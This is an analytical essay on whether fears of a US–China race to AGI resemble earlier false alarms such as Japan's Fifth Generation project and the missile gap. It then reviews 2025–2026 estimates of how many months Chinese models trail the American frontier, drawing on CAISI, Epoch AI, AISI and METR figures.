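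Even excluding MCC, the responses cost more than three times as much as the project that prompted them. Some of this money would probably have gone to computing anyway, since DARPA (formerly ARPA) had its own reasons to expand its research.

DARPA promised that its Strategic Computing Initiative would produce a vehicle that could drive itself, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. In 1985 the vehicle followed an empty road at walking pace. DARPA ended that project a few years later without a machine the Army could use, and moved much of the program's effort into parallel supercomputers. But the initiative also supported the self-driving vans at Carnegie Mellon University, one of which steered with a neural network by 1989. Another DARPA-backed program, DART, helped to schedule military transport during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91. Agency officials,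 who had a budget to defend, later claimed that DART alone had repaid thirty years of spending on artificial intelligence.

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), in Austin, Texas, pooled research money from competing American companies. Its first head was Bobby Inman, who had just retired as deputy director of the CIA. Congress made such ventures easier in 1984 by reducing their antitrust risk. The member companies were often unwilling to send MCC their best people or to use its results, and its board voted to close it in 2000. Its best-known project, Cyc, was an attempt to write down human common sense as rules. Cyc continued as a separate company but never acquired the general common sense its founders had hoped for.

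Britain had cut research on artificial intelligence after a hostile official review in 1973. The Alvey program revived this research with £200 million of public money and £150 million from industry. Evaluators later credited Alvey with bringing universities and companies together, but British computer firms did not become noticeably more competitive.

### When a false alarm pays off

These results support a reasonable defense of false alarms. Basic research is easy to underfund because its benefits are uncertain and often go to someone other than the funder. If exaggerated fear of a rival persuades a legislature to spend more on research, the country may still benefit. Driverless vehicles and parallel computing were worth studying whatever Japan did, whereas surplus missiles have no comparable use.

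Defending these warnings requires counting what the money would otherwise have bought. It also requires assuming that researchers remain free to choose good problems, but a race tends to push them toward the rival's. Japan's Fifth Generation project drew Western money into expert systems and logic, while the neural networks that later transformed the field received much less. Fear of Japan also encouraged promises that nobody could keep. When the machines disappointed, sponsors in the late 1980s cut funding for artificial intelligence, including for some researchers who had made no such promises. On balance, the scare over Japan probably did little lasting harm and some good. The case for the cybernetics scare is weaker, because it is hard to find any research that would not have happened without it.

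This reasoning holds only if faster progress is a benefit. In the 1980s, some computer scientists already doubted that it was. Severo Ornstein, an engineer who had helped build ARPANET, and other members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility objected to Strategic Computing because they thought that, if the program succeeded, unreliable machines might end up making decisions in a nuclear crisis.

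A program with dangerous results can do more harm than good even when the research is excellent. As an invented example, suppose a false alarm leads a government to spend $1 billion on work worth $3 billion, a gain of $2 billion. If the resulting haste also adds a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, the expected loss is $10 billion, five times the gain. Someone who thinks the added risk is below one in 5,000 would still favor the program.

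A dangerous program can outlast the alarm that started it, and nuclear weapons are the clearest historical example. The United States started its atomic bomb program because it feared a German bomb. By late 1944, Allied intelligence had learned that Germany was nowhere near having a weapon. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project as a result, but his colleagues carried on. The Minuteman missile program likewise continued after fears of a missile gap had ended.

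An alarm about advanced AI could still do good if it led to funding for better security or for research on keeping the systems under control. But a warning that a rival is ahead is mainly an argument for going faster. In 1983, responding to such a warning too eagerly wasted some money and produced a few disappointing machines. If AI systems could escape human control, spending that succeeded in speeding up their development could do more harm than spending that failed.

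## The claim that China is racing to AGI, 2017–2026

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in artificial intelligence by 2030. Like the Soviet plans for a national computer network, it was ambitious and public. According to *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020), some Americans took it as the start of a new technological competition. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017. It quotes a sponsored article by the defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS that described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history".

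China's 2017 AI plan reads like industrial policy. It called for Chinese AI to reach "world-leading levels" by 2030 and support an industry worth 1 trillion yuan. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (Obsolete, November 2024), converts this to $190 billion, though at the exchange rate of the time it was closer to $140 billion. Both figures are below the $224 billion that the data company Statista projected for the American AI market in 2030. The comparison slightly understates the plan's ambition, because officials set the target when the market was much smaller. But some forecasters think AGI could more than double income per person every year, and a government expecting that would be unlikely to aim for an industry this small.

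People who say that China is racing may mean that its leaders want to lead in AI, that its companies want to build AGI, or that the state is driving an effort to build AGI before the Americans do. China's 2017 AI plan is good evidence that its leaders want to lead in AI. Only a state drive for AGI would resemble the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the atomic bomb, but Americans soon began to invoke that project in their warnings.

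### The evidence behind each warning

The New Yorker reported in 2026 that Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions in public money to keep up. *Mutual AI Destruction*, Futurism's summary of the account, adds that he made the claim repeatedly and told officials who asked for a source, "I've heard things." *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) says that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a program. One official who looked into the claim concluded, "It was just being used as a sales pitch."

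Altman apparently gave the officials nothing they could check. Futurism takes the official's remark to mean that Altman made the story up, but the remark is also consistent with Altman repeating a rumor that suited him without knowing it was false.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned in 2021 that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It called for Pentagon spending on AI to rise fivefold and for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. China was a serious competitor, and its leaders had said they wanted to win. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Xi Jinping's October 2018 order to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", but neither the order nor the commission's warning showed that China had decided to build AGI.

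In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, traces the policy partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by controlling the computing power it needs. AI safety researchers had developed the idea to address misuse in general, but in 2021–22 the focus narrowed to China. The public case for the controls was about military uses, such as supercomputers that model weapons. Triolo objects that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to the military. Even if he is wrong, a Chinese army that wants better computers is a different problem from a Chinese state racing to AGI, and the controls are evidence only of what American officials feared.

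ChatGPT came out a month later, and AGI became a more pressing concern in Washington. According to Transformer, the belief spread there that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would have a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Axios reported in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials had calculated every move on AI to keep China from reaching AGI first.

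Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He called for a trillion-dollar program to build computing and energy capacity because he thought the survival of the free world was at stake. But he wrote that the Chinese Communist Party *would* wake up to AGI, which implies that it had not yet. He forecast a race and gave reasons to expect one, such as the military value of superintelligence, but later advocates often cited the race as a fact.

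In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending the American program. The report defined AGI as AI that at least equals humans in every area and also surpasses the sharpest humans at every task, so it is unclear which standard the program was supposed to meet. The report also referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed.

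The commission wanted Congress to fund an effort on a wartime scale, but it gave readers no way to check the premise that China was racing to AGI. The missing evidence does not prove Helberg wrong, because a commission may know things it cannot publish, just as Eisenhower could not reveal the U-2 flights.

The claim persisted even as the goal of the race changed. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and President Trump, on his first day in office, revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks cited R1 as proof that the race was close. But officials in the new administration disagreed about AGI, and another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction". Sacks said that winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Many people still cite strong Chinese models as evidence of a race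 to AGI, though what the models show is a contest for customers.

### Why China's intentions matter

According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), the case for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who controls it, and that a rival is already racing or likely to start.

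On one view, the United States would have reason to race to AGI even if it knew that China was not racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that advocates of racing see the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each country then does better by racing, whatever the other does (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 0).

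The numbers change if the winner may lose control of what it builds. Suppose, as an invented example, that this danger halves the value of racing, so that racing alone is worth 2 and racing together is worth 1. If *p* is the chance that the rival races, racing is worth 2 − *p* on average and holding back is worth 3 − 3*p*. Racing is now the better choice only if *p* is above one-half. A warning that persuaded a government to raise its estimate of *p* from 20 percent to 80 percent would change its decision from holding back to racing. The claim about China therefore matters most to people who take loss of control seriously, because those who ignore the danger would race whether or not China did.

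### What Beijing appears to want

The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer describes as China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread the use of AI across many industries, most urgently to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which had no finish line and changed whole economies over decades.

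The government's actions point the same way. It has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, which a state program to build AGI by the American method would probably require. Rendall and colleagues also see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. A government that expected these models to decide the balance of power would have reason to keep them secret.

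Chinese developers also spend much less than American ones. Zhipu AI raised about $2 billion through private funding and a stock market listing, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But Zhipu is only one startup, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement of a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI. That sum would buy a lot of computing power, but it is unclear from the announcement how much would go to AGI rather than to robots, factories and ordinary software.

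Some evidence does support the claim that China is racing to AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 commits China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Reuters reported that China had told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States for security reasons, so officials evidently think these people know something worth protecting. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

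The companies' aims are the strongest of these signs, because their leaders have stated them openly. But they do not establish what the state wants, just as Altman's ambitions did not make AGI an aim of American policy in 2017. The Five-Year Plan is worded cautiously, and Transformer reads this as a sign that the government has not chosen a particular approach. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a widely useful tool. Still, the goal appears, at least by name, in the country's main planning document.

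Official talk about superintelligence can express fear as well as ambition. The China specialist Matt Sheehan called a July 2024 party document the clearest sign yet that worries about AI safety had reached China's top leaders. That November, Xi told Biden he wanted more dialogue on AI. Lovely warns against taking such statements at face value, since any leader has a reason to sound cooperative.

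In the terms American intelligence agencies use, a state-run Chinese race to AGI in 2026 looks "unlikely," but that judgment warrants only "low confidence." Most of the evidence is public documents and company statements, and a secret program would not appear in either.

### Mirror imaging in both directions

The claim that China is racing to AGI often rests on the same reasoning as the Air Force's argument in 1960 that Moscow must be seeking missile superiority. People who make the claim reason that AGI would be decisive, that Chinese leaders can see this, and that they must therefore be trying to get it first. This assumes that Chinese leaders believe AGI would be decisive, which even Trump's advisers do not all believe.

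Many Americans in AI think the way to AGI is to train language models with ever more computing power. Several prominent Chinese scientists disagree. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of computer science's Turing Award, think AGI will need a body to act in the physical world. A Chinese program that followed their advice would look like robotics. American analysts who expect China to copy OpenAI could exaggerate how much of China's work is aimed at AGI and also miss some of the work that is.

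The case against a Chinese race can contain the same mistake. Critics note that Beijing has not centralized its computing power, but neither has Washington. American companies are pursuing AGI with private money in their own data centers, so by the critics' test the United States would not be racing either. The critics are looking for a Manhattan Project because that is how the American government once built a decisive weapon. Beijing could instead let several companies compete, help them with cheap loans and electricity, and step in later.

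The low spending is also ambiguous. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, it would not make sense for Chinese companies to bet everything on scale. Their spending may therefore reflect limited resources as much as their goals. If American export controls worked as intended, even Chinese companies that badly wanted AGI would spend less on computing, and an observer could mistake their lack of chips for a lack of interest.

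An analyst who reasons that China has little to gain from AGI risks repeating the mistake behind the underestimates of Soviet missiles in the 1960s, which was to substitute an outsider's idea of what is sensible for the rival's own. Evidence of what Chinese officials had funded and refused to fund, such as a decision to pool the best chips in one project, would be better.

### Who promoted the claim

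In *When the chips are down* (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim studied who spread the race story. They traced the argument through advertisements, white papers, congressional testimony and submissions to the government, and compared it with what the people using it wanted. The table gives examples from Liu's article in Transformer, which is based largely on the paper, with the likely benefit to each user of the argument.

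| Who | What they wanted, citing China | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir and Scale AI | more Pentagon spending on AI | military contracts (up to $10 billion for Palantir and $249 million for Scale) |
| OpenAI | faster construction of data centers, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules | lower costs and new customers |
| Anthropic | tighter controls on chip exports | weaker Chinese competitors |
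| Nvidia | looser controls on chip exports | sales in China |
| Aschenbrenner | a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy | profits for his hedge fund, which invests in both |

OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. Companies have also cited competition with China to oppose regulation, including particular safety laws. Mark Zuckerberg, who had courted the Chinese government in 2016, told senators in 2018 that limits on American work in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms".

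This research shows who used the argument and who stood to benefit, but not that the argument produced the benefits. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but AI also became far more capable in those years, so the request might have grown without any warnings about China. A company that sells AI to the armed forces could be warning about Chinese military AI because it profits from the warning or because the danger is real. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to find companies that gave the warning when it cost them money, or kept quiet when it would have made them money.

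Anthropic and Nvidia both talk about America winning, but they recommend opposite export policies, and each recommends the one that suits its business. That pattern is consistent with self-interest, but it doesn't show whether China is racing to AGI.

Self-interest also explains less about the people who designed the chip controls. According to Transformer, they included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risks at Oxford, and officials from a Washington research center funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. Those officials were not selling chips or software. The article discloses that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, so Liu was criticizing people close to the publication's backer. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews the literature and instead attributes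 the story largely to governments and policy commentators who treat AI as vital to national security and to a contest of ideologies.

Politicians of both parties had their own reasons for describing AI as a race with China. In May 2025 the Republican senator Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell said, "we want to win against China". Helberg, the commissioner who told Reuters that China was racing, advised Palantir's chief executive and later joined Trump's State Department.

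*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the view that the story "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction", and that the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies. "Fiction" fits Altman's reported 2017 claim but describes the present less well, because several Chinese companies are now openly trying to build AGI, whatever their government intends.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, has compared warnings of an AI race with the bomber and missile gaps, though he is not a critic of military AI. He told a Senate forum in *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)* (2023) that he was the only senior officer to have set up and led two Pentagon organizations for putting AI into use. He also discussed unofficial American and Chinese talks on AI in a podcast listed as CNAS's *An Inside Look at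 Track 2 AI Meetings* (2026). Lovely also compares the AGI race with the missile gap, and notes that OpenAI's chief lobbyist warned of a "compute gap" in 2024.

In all three cases, Americans inferred a rival's plans from what the rival could do and what they would have done in its place. But the 2017 AGI claim had less official support than the missile gap, because American intelligence agencies themselves forecast hundreds of Soviet missiles but reportedly looked for the Chinese project Altman alleged and found nothing. Most American leaders also say that the United States is ahead in AI and must stay there. In September 2026, Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was leading China.

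### If China is not racing yet

Some advocates of racing are surely sincere, as Transformer and Rendall et al. both accept, but sincere advocates can still be wrong. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". He later argued that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. Triolo treats this as a reversal, but the two positions are compatible, since a person can think a race is dangerous and also think that losing it would be worse.

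Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, wrote a long comment mostly supporting Lovely's article. Gwern drew on a report by Steve Hsu, who had long predicted that Chinese science would overtake Western science. After meeting investors, officials and researchers in Beijing and Shanghai in 2024, Hsu found no Chinese Manhattan Project and little interest in starting one. The leadership was more worried about chips, Taiwan and demographics. The people he met felt a "quiet confidence" that if the Americans achieved something important, China could catch up within a few years and make the money from it.

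Hsu's account is somewhat more credible because it went against what he usually argued. It also fits an older pattern. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* found that Chinese researchers' choice of topics generally lagged behind that of Americans in the 1990s and 2000s. But Hsu based his account on a set of conversations that took place before DeepSeek's success and the new Five-Year Plan. Chinese models have also trailed American ones by months, not the years he expected.

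Gwern then asked what an American victory would achieve. If the United States reached AGI a year before China, China would see that it was possible and start a crash program, perhaps with stolen or copied methods. The United States would have a year to sabotage that program, bomb it, buy China off or simply enjoy the economic growth. Gwern doubted that anyone had chosen among these options, and thought the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked the same question once they knew Germany had no bomb.

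Aschenbrenner had offered a partial answer, that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" some of it by slowing down to make its systems safe, and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes an American government that cares about safety and a Chinese government that does not attack first. The value of a one-year lead depends mostly on whether AGI can speed up AI research. If it can, a year might grow into a permanent advantage. If progress stays gradual, or if spies steal the methods, the lead could disappear before anyone used it.

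Intentions can also change quickly, so even if China is not racing now, it could be next year. In the 1960s the Soviet Union built the missiles that Khrushchev had only boasted of. Beijing could change its policy in a single meeting, but it would still need chips, electricity and data centers, which take much longer to acquire. The United States would therefore probably have some warning, although less if Chinese companies had already built most of what the state needed.

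The possibility of a sudden change is a reason to prepare, but preparing may cause the change. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety limits. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American controls push China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), drawing on earlier work by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave, noted that describing AI development as a race carries its own risks.

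The order of events does not show whether American warnings have changed Chinese policy. China's ambition to lead in AI was public before most of the warnings, so they did not create it. The reference to AGI in the 2026 Five-Year Plan came after nearly a decade of warnings, as the spiral model would predict. But AI also improved enormously in that time, and any large country might have added AGI to its plans.

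Other writers think Beijing's intentions matter less than its abilities. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, calls the contest between China and the United States "genuinely first-past-the-post", because having the best models, the most computing power and the most talent would help decide which country dominates. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees a barely controlled race between the superpowers alongside the one between companies. On this view, even if China wanted only economic growth, it could end up with AI that could break into American networks or design weapons, without its leaders having planned to use it that way.

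This is a sound reason to study Chinese AI closely and protect American systems from it, but a weaker reason to race toward AGI, because better defenses do not always require more powerful models. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that armed forces take years to absorb AI, so a lead of a few months gives them almost no advantage. It also reports that the 2026 American threat assessment describes Beijing's approach to AI as nationally coordinated. The article quotes Carlos Perez, a security analyst, who points out that China has unreleased models, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

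## American estimates of China's distance from the frontier, 2025–2026

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it said in its technical report that the model performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time. A month earlier, DeepSeek had said that the final training run for R1's base model cost $5.6 million, excluding research and earlier experiments. As the two claims spread, people combined them into a simpler one, that a small Chinese company had matched OpenAI for less than $6 million.

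The investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". On January 27 the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and President Trump said R1 should be a wake-up call for American industry. In April the House committee on competition with China described DeepSeek as a profound threat to national security and asked for tighter controls on chips.

R1 was close to the frontier, but not as close as DeepSeek had suggested. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures a model's lag from the day a commercially available closed model first scored as high to the day the model's own weights became public. By this measure R1 was 130 days behind an early version of o1, which OpenAI released on September 12, 2024. The finished o1 came out in December, about six weeks before R1. Still, the alarm had some basis. *How far behind are open models?*,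 an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around the time of R1.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published results from its own tests in September 2025. CAISI compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models with four American ones. The best American model scored highest on almost every benchmark, and in software engineering and cybersecurity it solved over 20 percent more tasks. Another American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost users 35 percent less. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

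These tests could not show how R1 had compared with American models in January, because the American models tested included GPT-5, which came out seven months after R1. Lutnick also had a reason to prefer a wide gap. In the same statement he called reliance on foreign AI dangerous, and his department promotes American technology abroad, so it gains from a low estimate of Chinese AI, unlike the Air Force in the 1950s, which gained from a high estimate of Soviet strength. CAISI's findings were more guarded than Lutnick's summary and included a rise of nearly 1,000 percent in downloads of DeepSeek models since January. Two months later CAISI judged that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, still lagged behind American models but was a sign of "growing depth" in Chinese AI.

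### The 2026 figures

Recent estimates from several groups put the gap at three to eight months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. Every model to top that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have followed seven months later on average, with delays ranging from four to fourteen months. On the same index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

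The lag looks longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that two Chinese models it tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields and placed it eight months behind the frontier.

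| Source | What it compares | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models with American ones, general index | since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | open-weight models with closed ones, general index | since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, five fields | April 2026 | 8 months |
| AISI | two Chinese open-weight models with closed ones, cybersecurity | 2026 | 4–7 months |
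| Epoch AI | open-weight models with closed ones, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models, general index | December 2026 | 3 months |

Half of these figures are about open-weight models in general. Writers often treat "open" and "Chinese" as the same thing because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but American companies release open weights too. On December 3, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. China was therefore about three months ahead in open-weight models, which a writer could easily misreport as a lead in AI as a whole.

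The lag also grows every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and it reached 93 days only because another 29 days passed. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23, when it was 52 days behind. A politician could therefore accurately describe the same model as seven weeks or three months behind.

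The Stanford AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, reports the gap as a percentage instead. Its 2026 edition put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March, based on ratings from a site where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The ratings work like chess ratings and stand near 1,500, so 2.7 percent is about 40 points, a lead with which the American model should win about 56 percent of the votes against the Chinese one. The percentage means little because the scale has an arbitrary starting point. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the lead to 1.6 percent, but the expected share of votes would stay the same.

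The United States has a large lead over China in AI investment and computing power. The same index reports about $286 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025 and about $12 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, although the Chinese figure leaves out much state funding. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China 15 percent. China's models show that it is not years behind, although an analyst who started from these figures, as CIA analysts once started from factory floor space, might conclude that it was. Much American money pays for serving customers rather than training new models, and repeating a result usually costs less than reaching it first.

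Public alarm has swung more widely than any of these measurements. In July 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' view that K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". Raschka finds that K3 was 95 days behind at its release. By October the doubts were on the Chinese side. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a column on whether K3.1 Pro had saved face after two quiet months, describes people wondering whether China's models were finished. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) offers an explanation for the swings, which is that a writer who predicts that "China will assuredly catch us in AI" reaches more readers than one who describes a complicated picture.

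### How CAISI turns test scores into months

CAISI's figure of eight months is the best documented of the official estimates. Its method comes from the statistics of school exams. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ*, each question *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*))

A model has an even chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit thousands of answers. It then plots ability against release date for the leading American and Chinese models and measures the gap in time between the two trends.

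On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. The gap varies greatly from test to test.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
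| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Cybersecurity challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |

V4 Pro did better than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in mathematics but fell far short on PortBench and the cybersecurity challenges. CAISI gives each of its five fields equal weight, which is reasonable, but the gap would be much smaller if mathematics counted for most of the score and larger if cybersecurity did.

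By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. This differs from CAISI's estimate partly because the two used different tests. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes it harder to suspect it of picking ones on which V4 Pro did badly. To check that it was running the model properly, it also repeated one of DeepSeek's tests and got the same score. It also reported a result that the Commerce Department probably did not want: V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, the reverse of CAISI's 2025 finding on cost.

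### Why AI resists counting

Satellites could photograph missile launchers, and one launcher was much like another. The closest equivalent for AI is benchmarks, which become less useful as models improve. Once the leading models all score above 90 percent, as they now do in competition mathematics, a test can no longer separate them, and the frontier has moved to abilities the test does not cover. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that by December 2024 DeepSeek's V3 had practically caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o on one set of older tests, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. But OpenAI had by then released o1, whose main advance was in longer reasoning.

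Another weakness of published tests is that a model may have seen the questions during training. *How far behind are open models?* reports that open models trail by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on private ones. Leaked questions would produce this difference, but it does not prove cheating, because private tests that demand longer and harder work, as PortBench does, would also produce it.

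Companies' own benchmark scores are on average 5.0 percentage points higher than independent ones, according to SPAR Research (2026), and this excess does not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies. In the same analysis, the measured gap between the two countries varies almost fivefold depending on the metric.

All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If both sides held their models back for the same length of time, the delays would cancel out. But if an American company waited four months to release a model and a Chinese company waited one, a public gap of three months would mean a real gap of six.

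Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, makes the figures even harder to interpret. American companies accuse Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, and 佘 writes that three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, have also taken action against it. Moonshot replies that K3's gains came from a new design. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had strengthened their defenses. This is evidence against the claim that Chinese progress comes only from copying, but distillation may still have contributed, since the defenses may not stop all of it and a developer can reuse answers it collected earlier.

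If copying matters a great deal, the lag reflects American security as much as Chinese skill. Chinese models would tend to stay a few months behind whatever the Americans released, and would fall further behind if their developers could no longer obtain answers from American models. A short lag would then not prove that China was about to overtake, because copying helps a developer follow much more than it helps it lead.

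### What a lag of a few months is worth

The difference in capability that a lag in months represents depends on how fast models are improving. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. It reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a lag of *L* months shortens the length by a factor of 2^(*L*/3.6), which is about 1.8 for three months and about 3.9 for seven.

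If the best American model can handle 27-hour tasks, the highest figure METR gives for a public model, a model three months behind would manage tasks of about 15 hours, and one seven months behind about 7. These figures are only illustrative, because METR's tasks are largely software, the lags come from other tests, and Chinese models may not follow the same curve.

The calculation does show why a steady lag can become more important, since a rival that stays three months behind falls further behind in ability when progress speeds up. In early 2025 METR had estimated a doubling time of seven months, and at that rate a three-month lag is a factor of only 1.35.

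For some dangers, China's distance from the frontier hardly matters. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A criminal who downloads such a model doesn't need the best one in the world. But in a military contest, the number of chips matters as well as the quality of the model, because a side with five times the computing power can run about five times as many copies at once.

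### What the intelligence agencies have told the public

The director of national intelligence's Annual Threat Assessment is the intelligence community's public summary of dangers to the United States. The 2025 edition judged that China "almost certainly" had a "multifaceted, national-level strategy" to replace the United States as the "most influential AI power by 2030". The words "almost certainly" applied to the existence of the strategy, which China had published in 2017, and not to its chance of success, though a hurried reader could miss the difference.

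The 2026 edition gave AI much more prominence. It called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The assessment also warned that other powers' "robust progress" was challenging American advantages, and that China was "driving AI adoption at scale" using its talent, data, state money and foreign partnerships. When Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, presented the assessment to senators in March, she added that humans must remain in control of AI and of machines that might act against Americans' interests.

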